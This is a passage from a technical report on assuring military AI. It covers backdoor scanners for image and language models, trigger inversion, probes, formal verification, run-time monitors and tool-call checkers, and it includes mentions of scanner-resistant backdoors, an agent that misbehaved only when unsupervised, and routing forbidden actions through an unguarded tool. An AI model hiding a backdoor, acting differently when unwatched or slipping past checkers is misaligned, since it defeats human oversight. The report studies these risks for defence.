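2. If all of them started from one public model, subtract its weights, so that only later changes remain.
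3. Rescale each block of weights, so that blocks with large values don't dominate.
4. Keep the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from poisoned models when considered one at a time.
5. Fit a classifier that multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability.

When models are trained from random starting weights, the weights in each block need to be sorted by size before the models can be compared. Two such models can do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so the 500th weight in one may not correspond to the 500th in the other. On one set of traffic-sign models, sorting raised the AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. On street-scene models that were all derived from the same public models, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, because the original positions carried useful information.

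The method works, but no one can fully explain why. Huster and colleagues expected poisoned models to have larger weights, since such models must react strongly to a small trigger. In one round of image models, the overall weight sizes of clean and poisoned models overlapped so much that a simple cut-off did no better than chance. A classifier given the sizes block by block was still right 64% of the time. The lack of an explanation weakens an assurance case, because it is hard to argue that a pattern will appear in a new supplier's model if nobody knows why it accompanies backdoors.

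### Why a buyer with one model may be stuck

Huster and colleagues found that each of their classifiers generally needed about 50 training models of the same architecture. In a round with only about 23 models per classifier, many of the classifiers performed poorly. After the team added more models, the average AUC was still only 0.77.

A ministry that has bought one detector will not have 50 similar ones, half of them deliberately poisoned, but it could train them if it knew the architecture and had similar training data. At 20 hours of computing per model, this would take 1,000 hours, which is affordable. Almost no buyer could do the same for a large commercial language model.

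The buyer would also have to guess what kind of backdoor to plant in the training set. In a small experiment on pictures of clothing, classifiers trained on models poisoned with one trigger recognised models poisoned with another, with AUCs between 0.83 and 1.00 when the weights were sorted. But the method's AUC was 0.52, close to guessing, in the TrojAI object-detection round of February 2023, where the hidden models differed from the released ones in both their triggers and their general make-up. The buyer's situation is closer to that round than to the clothing experiment.

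### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the harm. Suppose an enemy planted a backdoor that makes the detector classify a tank as civilian whenever a certain panel is on its side. The analyst doesn't know what the panel looks like, so the software tries to construct it:

1. Take a few dozen clean images of tanks.
2. Place the same random patch on each one.
3. Calculate how each pixel of the patch would have to change to make the model more confident that the tanks are civilian.
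4. Change the pixels slightly in that direction, while penalising large patches.
5. Repeat until the patch works or stops improving.

In symbols, the software looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

error(model((1 − m) × x + m × p), t) + λ × size of m

Here x is a clean image, t is the wrong answer the attacker would want, m determines where the pattern covers the image, and λ sets the penalty for the pattern's size. The penalty matters because a pattern covering the whole tank would fool even a clean model, but a small one that works on nearly every image is suspicious.

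The analyst must repeat the search for each pair of correct and incorrect classes, which means 9,900 searches for a model with 100 classes. Object detectors add more combinations because the patch can affect many possible boxes. Reese and colleagues report that several existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for one such model, though the rules allowed ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts reduced this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising searches early.

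Clean models cause false alarms because they have natural weaknesses. On some clean object detectors, the search constructed a patch that worked more than half the time. The Purdue team therefore compared the features in the patch with the ordinary differences between the two classes. If a patch simply makes a tank look more like a lorry, it probably exploits something the model legitimately learned.

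Trigger inversion has a large advantage over weight analysis because it produces something a tester can try. The team can print the recovered patch, fix it to a tank and see whether the detector's bounding box disappears. The patch may look meaningless to a person, though. In a 2024 competition, 100 people tried to identify triggers recovered by a TrojAI method, choosing from eight options each time. A clownfish was recognised by 92% of them, a strawberry by only 17% and a wood-grain texture by 5%, compared with about 12.5% expected from guessing. The printed test is therefore better evidence than an analyst's opinion of what the patch shows.

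An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist the search. TrojAI researchers built one by changing how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that the small steps in the search no longer lead towards the trigger.

### What worked, and where it stopped working

The table gives the best AUC listed for each approach in seven TrojAI rounds. The inversion column includes some related methods, such as measuring how sensitive a model's output is to each part of its input.

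| Task and round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation in a simulated world, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigation in varied simulated worlds, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware in phone apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
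| Hostile network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two object-detection rounds are the closest to the armoured-vehicle detector. The first used two architectures and one dataset, which gave weight analysis a consistent baseline for spotting changes. The second used more architectures and datasets, and weight analysis did much worse, while inversion remained effective. Testing a supplier's unfamiliar model would probably be more like the second round.

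Larger models also made weight analysis harder. When a model has more capacity than its task needs, a backdoor can be spread across the weights in changes too small to stand out. Huster and colleagues suggest that developers could make poisoning easier to detect by using models no larger than the task requires.

Two teams scored a perfect 1.00 on large language models in the April 2024 round, yet Reese and colleagues conclude that these models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The apparent contradiction comes from what the round contained.

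Words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, so a scanner cannot simply adjust a phrase step by step to find a trigger. The Purdue team therefore searched for the planted response instead. A poisoned model that has learned to produce one particular sentence will tend to predict the rest of it when given the first word, even in an unrelated conversation. The scanner tries each possible first word and looks for an unusually predictable continuation. SRI International, another contractor, looked for sequences that the model seemed to have memorised.

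Both methods suited the round, in which triggers and responses were fixed strings of words and each included backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. There were only 12 hidden models. If six were clean, a scanner with no false alarms would have shown only that its false-alarm rate was below about 39%, by the zero-failure rule used earlier for civilian vehicles. A backdoor in a military assistant might make it omit one country's ships from its summaries, which would be worded differently each time, so the scanner would have no fixed sentence to find. The trigger could also be a situation, as in an experimental agent that misbehaved only when it inferred that nobody was supervising it.

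Finding a backdoor still leaves the buyer with a damaged model. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before)

The fidelity of a backdoor repair depends on how much it reduces the attack's success and how much ordinary accuracy it preserves. A repair that cuts the attack's success from 95% to 10% and lowers ordinary accuracy from 92% to 88% has a fidelity of about 0.86. One method scored at least 0.94 on image models, but the best score on a snapshot of the language-model leaderboard was about 0.52. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. A defence buyer who confirms a backdoor would usually do better to reject the model than to repair it.

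### What a positive scan means

Suppose 1 in 100 supplied models is poisoned, and a scanner catches 90% of the poisoned models but also flags 5% of the clean ones. If it scans 10,000 models, the expected results are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged models are poisoned, so a positive result means about a 15% chance of a backdoor. Ten of the 9,415 models that passed are poisoned, so a negative result lowers the chance from 1% to about 0.1%.

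As with the detector's boxes, the chance that a positive result is correct depends on the base rate, which here is the share of models that are poisoned. In a TrojAI round, where roughly half the models were poisoned, a positive result from the same scanner would be right about 95% of the time. If only 1 model in 10,000 were poisoned, it would be right about 0.2% of the time. Nobody knows what proportion of supplied models is poisoned. When TrojAI researchers ran their methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems.

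A flag should therefore lead to further tests rather than automatic rejection. A second scanner with the same error rates would reduce the 585 flagged models to 81 poisoned and about 25 clean ones, so about 77% of the models flagged twice would be poisoned. This assumes that the two scanners' errors are independent. If odd but harmless features in the same clean models trigger false alarms in both scanners, and the second repeats 60% of the first one's false alarms, that share falls to about 21%. Pairing weight analysis with trigger inversion is more promising than pairing two similar weight classifiers, because inversion produces a candidate trigger patch that testers can try on the model.

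The 90% figure is also suspect because it applies to backdoors like those used to test the scanner. A hostile intelligence service with a copy of the scanner could keep adjusting its backdoor until the model passed, and the true detection rate for that model would be zero. The negative result would then be no evidence that the model was clean, even though the arithmetic above was correct for ordinary cases.

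### Probes and learned features in language models

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple test of whether those numbers contain a particular piece of information, for instance that a backdoor has just been triggered. In the TrojAI experiment, the researchers built each probe in three steps:

1. They gave a poisoned model some texts that set off its backdoor and others that did not, and recorded the activations at the end of each text.
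2. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction separating the two.
3. For a new text, they measured how far its activations lay in that direction. A high score suggested that the backdoor was active.

They tried this on 40 poisoned models, at every layer. The best layer for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Taking the best of more than 30 layers inflates the result somewhat, but most probes did well from about the fourth layer onwards, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer.

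A probe might have succeeded just by recognising the trigger's last word, so the researchers added that word to some of the clean texts as a decoy. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, but those on later layers still worked. So the later layers held information about the whole trigger or about the response the model was about to give.

The scores depended most on how the attacker had trained the backdoor. The average best score was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. An attacker who knew that a buyer used probes would therefore have a reason to choose the second design.

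The more serious limit is that the researchers had to know each trigger in advance to build the probe. Such a probe can help study a backdoor that someone has already found, or raise an alarm when it becomes active, but it can't search a supplied model for an unknown backdoor.

Learned features might fill that gap. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that rewrites the first model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. It learns these features without labels, and an analyst then works out what each one represents from the texts that activate it. In principle, a feature might represent a trigger the analyst had not been told about.

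TrojAI's trial did not show that the autoencoder had learned anything about the backdoor in the poisoned model. The researchers compared which features became active in clean and poisoned models on texts containing the trigger word "playfully", the decoy word "talkative", or neither. If the trigger had activated a distinctive feature, the poisoned model's active features should have overlapped less between triggered and ordinary texts. The overlap did fall in several layers, but it also fell between texts that were all harmless. The researchers suggest using knowledge of the backdoor to guide future training. That may produce a clearer feature, but buyers don't have this knowledge, and the method appeals to them mainly because it doesn't require it.

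Probes and learned features are therefore research tools for this purpose. The TrojAI experiments used models that the testers had themselves poisoned with known phrases, so they can't establish how either method would perform on a commercial assistant.

### Explanations for operators

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI) instead examined whether explanations could help the people using a system. DARPA launched it in 2016 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, according to *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025). *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) describes appropriate reliance as neither trusting a system too much nor ignoring it when it would help.

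Under DARPA's evaluation framework, reproduced in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a good explanation should give users a more accurate mental model of how the system behaves. This should improve their performance with the system, which should in turn lead to appropriate trust. The framework also covers the trade-offs of explanation. For example, a drone that has to interact with its user might work more slowly but be more likely to succeed.

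The XAI study *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) found benefits along most of this chain. Participants performed a task in the video game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, and then with the helper after seeing explanations of it. The explanations improved their understanding of when the helper would do well or badly, and their results improved too. Without explanations, the helper did not significantly improve their results. Because the explanations came last, practice may account for part of the gain. The study is still evidence that people can use information about a system's strengths and weaknesses to decide when to rely on it.

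Higher trust alone is a poor measure of an explanation's success. Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that explanations significantly increased users' trust in a system and acceptance of it. Higher trust is an improvement only if users had trusted the system too little. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment with 41 people in which the AI made the same wrong decisions for two groups. Those who saw a misleading explanation were 9.8 times more likely to trust the AI than those who saw none. A plausible heat map could similarly strengthen automation bias among drone crews.

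Suppose crews review 100 boxes, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without heat maps, they accept 70 of the right boxes and 8 of the wrong ones. With heat maps, they accept 76 and 12. Trust rises, and correct decisions increase from 82 to 84, but the crews also accept four more false marks on civilian vehicles. A programme that measured only trust or overall accuracy would record an improvement and miss the added danger.

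### Which claims this evidence can support

In an assurance case, evidence from a model's internals can directly support a claim about what an analyst searched for and found. Most claims about how the system will behave also need tests of that behaviour.

| Claim | What internal evidence contributes | Behavioural test needed |
|---|---|---|
| A named scanner did not flag this version of the model at a stated threshold | Enough to support the claim alone | None |
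| The model contains a backdoor | A recovered trigger, or a suspicious pattern in the weights | Trying the trigger on new images, then on real vehicles |
| The model contains no backdoor | A lower probability, if the scanner suits this type of model | Red-teaming and field tests, which lower it further but can't prove the claim |
| The detector recognises tanks and not mud | A heat map that shows where to look | Tanks on other ground, and mud without tanks |
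| Explanations help crews to make better decisions | Almost nothing | A trial with and without explanations, counting both kinds of error |

The first claim gives an official a definite fact to weigh, even if it seems modest. It is more useful if the case also records how often the scanner caught backdoors planted in models of the same architecture. Without that record, the official can't tell whether the scanner found nothing because the model is clean or because the scanner doesn't work on it.

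Ordinary recall tests can't replace the scan, because a well-made backdoor leaves performance on normal images unchanged. A buyer without access to the model's parameters has to rely more on red-teaming and on checks of where the model and its data came from.

A scan result also applies only to the weights scanned, so it no longer holds if the developer retrains the detector, for example on winter images. Retraining doesn't reliably remove an existing backdoor either. Early research on image classifiers showed that a backdoor could survive when a developer adapted a poisoned model to a new task. The unit should therefore scan each retrained version before installing it.

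## Proving limits and enforcing them in use

Scans of a model's internals can lower the probability of hidden misbehaviour, but they can't rule it out. A formal proof can rule it out within a limited domain, by showing that the network's output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated region. Unlike a test of a million inputs, the proof covers the whole region, including any input in it that an enemy might choose. However, someone has to define both the region and the property mathematically, and current tools have to be able to handle the network. Where either condition fails, engineers can leave the network unproven and put a simpler component between it and the outside world to enforce the limits.

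### A proof by hand

Suppose a tiny network controls a drone's brake. Its inputs are closeness to a boundary, c, and speed, s, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. It has two internal units:

first unit = max(0, c + s)

second unit = max(0, c − s)

brake command = first unit − second unit

A standard step in neural networks, called a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The autopilot accelerates on any command below −0.5, so the proof must show that the command never falls below −0.5.

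The simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest value each unit could take. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) explains that software passes these bounds from layer to layer to produce a range that contains every possible output but may be wider than the true range.

| Range of c (s runs from 0 to 1) | First unit | Second unit | Brake command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 |
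| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 |

The first row neither proves nor refutes the property. Its lower bound of −1 combines a first unit of 0, which occurs only when c is 0, with a second unit of 1, which occurs only when c is 1, and no input can satisfy both conditions. Splitting the range of c in half raises the lower bound on the command to at least −0.5 in each half, which proves the property for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

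Treating the second unit's two cases separately gives an exact answer. The command equals 2s when c is at least s and c + s otherwise, so the command is never negative. But each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, and a network with 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on exact methods.

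### ACAS Xu

The best-known networks in this field come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

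These networks suit formal proof because their inputs are a few physical quantities. For example, one property is that the network must not advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. An engineer can define "directly ahead and approaching" as ranges of distance, angle and speed.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a tool that checked such properties on networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. As *DeepSafe* (2017) explains, the tool solves the network's weighted sums first and postpones the ReLUs, many of which turn out not to affect the answer. It never proves a false property (soundness) and settles every query if given enough time (completeness). A query could take days, and some of the original queries never finished.

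The same queries are now routine. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47. The winner, α,β-CROWN, needed a second or two for many of the queries.

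Even 186 proofs would not show that the aircraft never collide, because each query covers one advisory at one moment, but an encounter is a sequence of advisories during which both aircraft move. The proofs also can't show that the ten properties were the right ones to check.

### What the tools could handle in 2026

The competition's main track contained 3,373 queries, and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them. The table gives its results on six of the 24 sets.

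| Network | Parameters | Property | Queries settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Acceptable scores across stated ranges of position and speed | 186 of 186 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same class after the camera moves about 0.01 mm or turns 0.00025° | 99 of 100 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after limited changes to some or all pixels | 18 of 18 |
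| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45, all refuted |
| Reduced version of the YOLO object detector | Not clearly stated | At least one box still marks the object after small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 |

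The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool handled a classifier with 138 million parameters but left many queries unresolved on transformers less than a thousandth of that size, whose internal calculations are harder to bound. Easy queries had also been removed from the transformer set, so the tool's success rate on it isn't typical.

The size of the region matters more for military use. The classifiers in the second row give the same output when the camera moves by 0.01 mm, which a drone flying at 20 m/s covers in half a millionth of a second. The YOLO result is the closest to the armoured-vehicle detector, but the network accepts images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The property also requires only one box to survive, so the network could add ten false boxes to the same picture without violating it.

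Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this can reduce its accuracy. One competition set used networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. For the larger of two permitted pixel changes, 8/255, the best such network classified about 58% of unaltered pictures correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 90%. Tools could prove for only about 35% of the pictures that the network would classify them correctly under every permitted change.

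The proof tools contain bugs. Across the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from one tool, 94 from another and one from α,β-CROWN. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the transformer queries, the tool ACT, which came tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200. The proofs may be right, but the proposers had already removed most queries with known counterexamples, so this set is poor at exposing false proofs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would let a defence buyer accept a result without trusting the tool that produced it.

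The network in use also differs from the network in the proof. Many verification tools model the network with exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to a boundary can depend on the software that runs the network. If a developer compresses a model to fit a small computer on a drone, a proof about the original may not apply.

### Why "recognises a tank" cannot be proved

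To prove that a detector recognises tanks, an engineer would need a mathematical description of every image that shows a tank. It would have to include tanks in mud, tanks half behind barns and tanks with branches on their turrets, but exclude lorries carrying long pipes. Nobody can write this description, and if somebody could, it would itself be a detector, so there would be no need to train one.

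An engineer can write a local property, for example that a detector which draws a box in a given photograph will still draw one after any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel. A proof of this property would not establish that the photograph shows a tank, because a person supplied that label. It also would not cover a photograph taken a second later, in which the edges of the tank have moved and many pixels have changed by far more than 1/255.

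A partial solution is to describe scenes with a second network. One set of problems in the competition joins an image generator to a network that estimates distance. The generator produces a picture from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings. The engineer can then require the estimated distance to be close to the requested one for all inputs within small ranges. The best tools proved that this requirement held in 8 of 21 cases and that it failed in 12. But each proof covers only pictures that the generator can make, and it is still unknown whether those include what a camera would see over a real battlefield.

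Systems that process language are harder still to verify. The safeNLP benchmark represents each sentence as 30 numbers. Each query tests whether a small classifier gives the same answer throughout a box drawn around several rewordings. The two leading tools proved 418 of the 1,080 queries and refuted 662. A refutation may rest on a point in the box that corresponds to no real sentence, and a proof doesn't cover rewordings outside the box. These results are far from a proof about a military assistant with billions of parameters.

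### Enforcing a limit while the system runs

Limits on position, height and speed are much easier to state than the content of an image. Engineers can enforce them through run-time assurance, which has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, such as a learned model, which flies the drone in normal conditions
- a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler component that checks where the drone is heading
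- a trusted backup, such as braking to a hover
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over

The monitor can't wait until the drone reaches the boundary, because the drone needs room to stop. It has to act while the backup can still succeed. For straight-line braking, the required distance is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

Suppose the drone flies at 20 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 20 × 0.5 = 10 m before braking starts and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, so it needs 60 m to stop. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 m, the monitor must act when the boundary appears to be 65 m away.

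The rule should use the drone's current speed. At 10 m/s the stopping distance is 17.5 m, so a fixed trigger at 65 m would keep the drone out of airspace it could use safely. At 25 m/s, perhaps with the wind behind it, the drone needs about 91 m to stop, so the fixed trigger would be too late.

An assurance case that the drone stays inside its boundary then needs no claim about how the learned controller works. It depends on the monitor, the backup, the sensors and the drone's real braking performance, all of which are easier to check than a large network. It still holds after the controller is retrained, provided none of these parts changes.

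Aircraft already enforce safety limits in flight. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic ground-collision avoidance, which predicts when an aircraft will hit terrain, then rolls its wings level and pulls it up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16s, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots black out.

A monitor for the armoured-vehicle detector can check whether the detector is within its operating envelope, but not whether the boxes it draws are correct. The monitor could hide the boxes when the sun is less than ten degrees above the horizon or the drone is above 600 metres, and tell the crew why. It could not correct a box drawn around a lorry mistaken for a tank, because that would require a simpler component that recognises tanks more reliably than the detector does.

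### What the X-62A flights showed

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA used it in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme to move learned controllers from simulation to a real fighter. Learned agents first flew it in early December 2022, on multiple flights over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

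Less than a year later, the teams were flying AI-controlled aircraft in dogfights against human-piloted F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The teams started with defensive manoeuvres before trying offensive, nose-to-nose engagements, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

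Before flying an agent, teams tested it in software simulation and then in simulation with real hardware. In flight, human safety pilots were aboard, and a "safety trip" system could intervene when the aircraft reached a preset limit. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said this system's design let the team update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new airworthiness or safety issues. With this kind of run-time assurance, the team did not have to certify each new network from the beginning.

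The flights showed that learned agents could control a full-size fighter in fast, close manoeuvres under these protections. They are much weaker evidence of how safe an agent would be without those protections. Even if none of the 21 flights broke a safety limit, the zero-failure rule used for the detector would show only that the rate of flights breaking one was below about 13%. The software also changed by an average of nearly 4,800 lines per flight, so the flights did not test a single version. The announcement does not say how many engagements were flown or how many times the safety system intervened, which would have helped to show how often the agents needed it.

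Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told ExecutiveGov (2024) that the team had to solve dogfighting to start testing autonomous AI in the air, so winning dogfights was not the main purpose. Conditions were easier than in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that VISTA did not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat.

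A separate series of tests on the X-62A examined the monitor itself. In five flights and 14 test scenarios, Singletary and colleagues used a run-time monitor called Guardrails to enforce limits on acceleration, altitude and position, sometimes in combination. The monitor repeatedly simulates the backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. It then calculates the smallest margin to any limit on the way, and checks that the aircraft would end in a condition, such as level flight, that it could hold indefinitely. As the margin shrinks, the monitor mixes the backup into the command:

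command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

Here λ is 0 far from any limit and rises to 1 at the limit. If a controller's output were zero braking and the backup's were 4 m/s², a λ of 0.25 would produce braking of 1 m/s². Earlier monitors often switched fully to the backup, which is simpler to analyse but takes all control from the pilot at once.

The pilots deliberately tried to break the limits, and all of the limits held. Pilots doing this are a good stand-in for a faulty learned controller, but the flights did not test the monitor with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a learned controller with a related monitor that steered the X-62A away from another aircraft, but only in simulation. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a monitor would keep a learned controller within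 its limits in flight, but neither demonstrates it.

### Checking an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, such as "send drone 4 to this location". A checker can examine each call before the other software carries it out. Richard and colleagues describe constraint languages, which testers use to write precise rules about which actions need prior authorisation. The checker blocks any call that breaks these rules.

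Suppose an agent ranks the detector's boxes and can send a target list to a weapons cell. A rule might let it send the list only if a named officer has approved that exact version within the past ten minutes. The checker can enforce this by comparing a name, a version number and a time, without having to analyze the agent's reasoning. If the agent adds a vehicle after the approval, the version number changes and the checker blocks the list from being sent.

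Some designs work in two stages. Engineers first prove that the rules as a whole have a required property, for example that no permitted sequence of calls can release a list without approval. In use, the checker only has to compare each call with the rules, which takes little time.

A weaker approach is a probabilistic contract, which sets a minimum probability that the agent will comply. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of complying on each run and the runs are independent, there is still a 63% chance of at least one violation in 1,000 runs. That risk may be tolerable when the contract covers the format of a summary, but not when it covers the release of a target list, where a blocking rule is more suitable.

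Richard and colleagues warn that a mission goal in ordinary language is less specific than a property engineers can prove. For example, "do not send a drone outside this area" can be a rule, unlike "support the company's advance". The checker also can't verify that an approved list is right, so if the officer approves a list that includes a civilian lorry, the call satisfies the rule.

### When the rule, the sensor or the backup is wrong

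A monitor replaces the need to trust the learned controller with the need to trust a few simpler parts, and a fault in any of those parts can make the monitor fail.

| Faulty part | Drone | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The stored map omits a newly closed area, so the drone may enter it | The rule covers the target-list tool but not the messaging tool, so the agent can send the same coordinates as text |
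| Sensor or record | False satellite signals make the boundary look 100 m further away than it is | The database still shows an approval that the officer has withdrawn |
| Backup | With a heavy load the drone brakes at only 3 m/s², so it needs about 77 m to stop | The agent cancels a flight plan and the checker blocks the replacement, leaving the company without a drone |

The sensor fault has the worst result in the drone example. The monitor would brake when the drone appeared to be 65 m from the boundary but was already 35 m past it, and the drone would travel another 60 m before stopping. If the learned controller uses the same satellite receiver, it will have the same position error. An independent position source, such as a camera whose images are matched to a map, would let the monitor detect the disagreement and brake earlier.

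The backup fault is less severe but easier to overlook, because a drone that always stopped within 60 m in trials may never have flown downwind with its heaviest load. Under those conditions, with the trigger at 65 m, it would stop about 12 m beyond the boundary. Agents also need a carefully designed backup, as much as the drone does, because refusing an action isn't always safe. In the flight-plan case, the backup might restore the old plan and alert an officer.

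Larger margins protect against some of these faults but make the system less useful. In a patrol area 400 m wide, a trigger 65 m from each edge leaves a strip 270 m wide where the controller can fly at full speed, while a trigger at 120 m leaves only 160 m. If the monitor interferes too often, crews may turn it off.

Testers should therefore challenge the monitor by replacing the learned controller with one built to head for the boundary, as the pilots deliberately did in the X-62A. They can vary speed, wind, load and position error, and count crossings. By the zero-failure rule, 299 independent attempts without a crossing would support a claim that fewer than 1% of such attempts succeed, but only under the mix of conditions tested. For an agent, the equivalent test uses a program that requests forbidden actions by every route the agent's tools allow, including calls that look harmless individually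 but together have a forbidden effect.

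## Testing the whole system with its operators

Even if the drone stays inside its boundary and the detector works well, the company on the ground may not get a warning in time, because the warning also depends on a camera, a radio link, a screen, an operator and a second radio. Suppose the detector boxes 90% of armoured vehicles, the link delivers 95% of those boxes in time, and the operator looks at 85% of the delivered boxes while they still matter. Suppose also that the operator accepts 90% of the boxes viewed in time, and that 92% of the resulting warnings reach the company before it is too late. Multiplying these five rates, the company gets a timely warning for about 60% of the vehicles.

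Raising the detector's recall to 95% would increase the result to about 64%. Using a better screen layout to raise the third figure from 85% to 95% would instead increase the result to about 67%, and might cost less than retraining the model. The multiplication is valid only if the team measures each step on the output of the previous step. An operator who accepts 90% of correct boxes on clear video at a desk may accept far fewer when the link has blurred the picture.

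### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people aboard. Patriot's software followed human-written rules, so the failures did not come from a learned model. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the Tornado loss describes faults in almost every part of the system.

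Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the system's rules for that class were very broad. The battery requested electronic identification and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

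People approved the launch with little evidence except the software's own classification. Human review protects against a machine's error only if the reviewer has time, some independent information and a reason to doubt.

A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically, and it wanted operators to have more control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties among up to 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances for a mistake and made even a very rare error likely. Firing trials against incoming missiles could not have exposed this problem. A more useful trial would have sent friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment towards a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters.

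### From simulation to operational test

Programmes usually add real components in stages, because faults are cheaper to find on a computer than on a range.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show about the detector | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software, sometimes with real crews at the screens | Results over thousands of routes, including crashes and lost links | Whether real video and real crews behave the same way |
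| Hardware in the loop | The ground station and radio, fed with recorded or artificial scenes | Delays, dropped frames and failures after a restart | The effects of weather, vibration and flight |
| Range trial | The whole drone, flown over vehicles with trackers | Recall and wrong marks on live video | Tired crews and an enemy who hides |
| Exercise | Whole units and an opposing force | Whether warnings change what the company does | The cause of a single failure, because nobody can repeat the day exactly |
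| Operational test | A production-like system with typical users | Whether the system does its job well enough to field | Conditions and enemy methods that nobody included |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing is good at exposing timing faults. The users wanted a box to appear within five seconds of a vehicle entering the picture. In the laboratory, the model takes 0.2 seconds. On the real equipment, sending the video takes 1.2 seconds, running the model on the ground station's slower computer takes 0.9, the software waits 2.0 for a steady box, and the display adds 0.4. The system passes with a total of 4.5 seconds. When testers weaken the radio signal, sending the video takes 2.5 seconds and the total rises to 5.8, so the system fails even though the model has not changed.

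Teams can also mix the stages. The Department of Defense (2025) recommends live, virtual and constructive testing for autonomous systems. Live testing uses real people and equipment, virtual testing has real people operate simulated equipment, and constructive testing simulates both. A test of the detector might combine one real drone crew with 30 simulated vehicles and a simulated headquarters that keeps interrupting the crew. This costs much less than assembling 30 armoured vehicles, but the result depends on how well the simulated parts imitate real ones.

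### How testers validate a simulation

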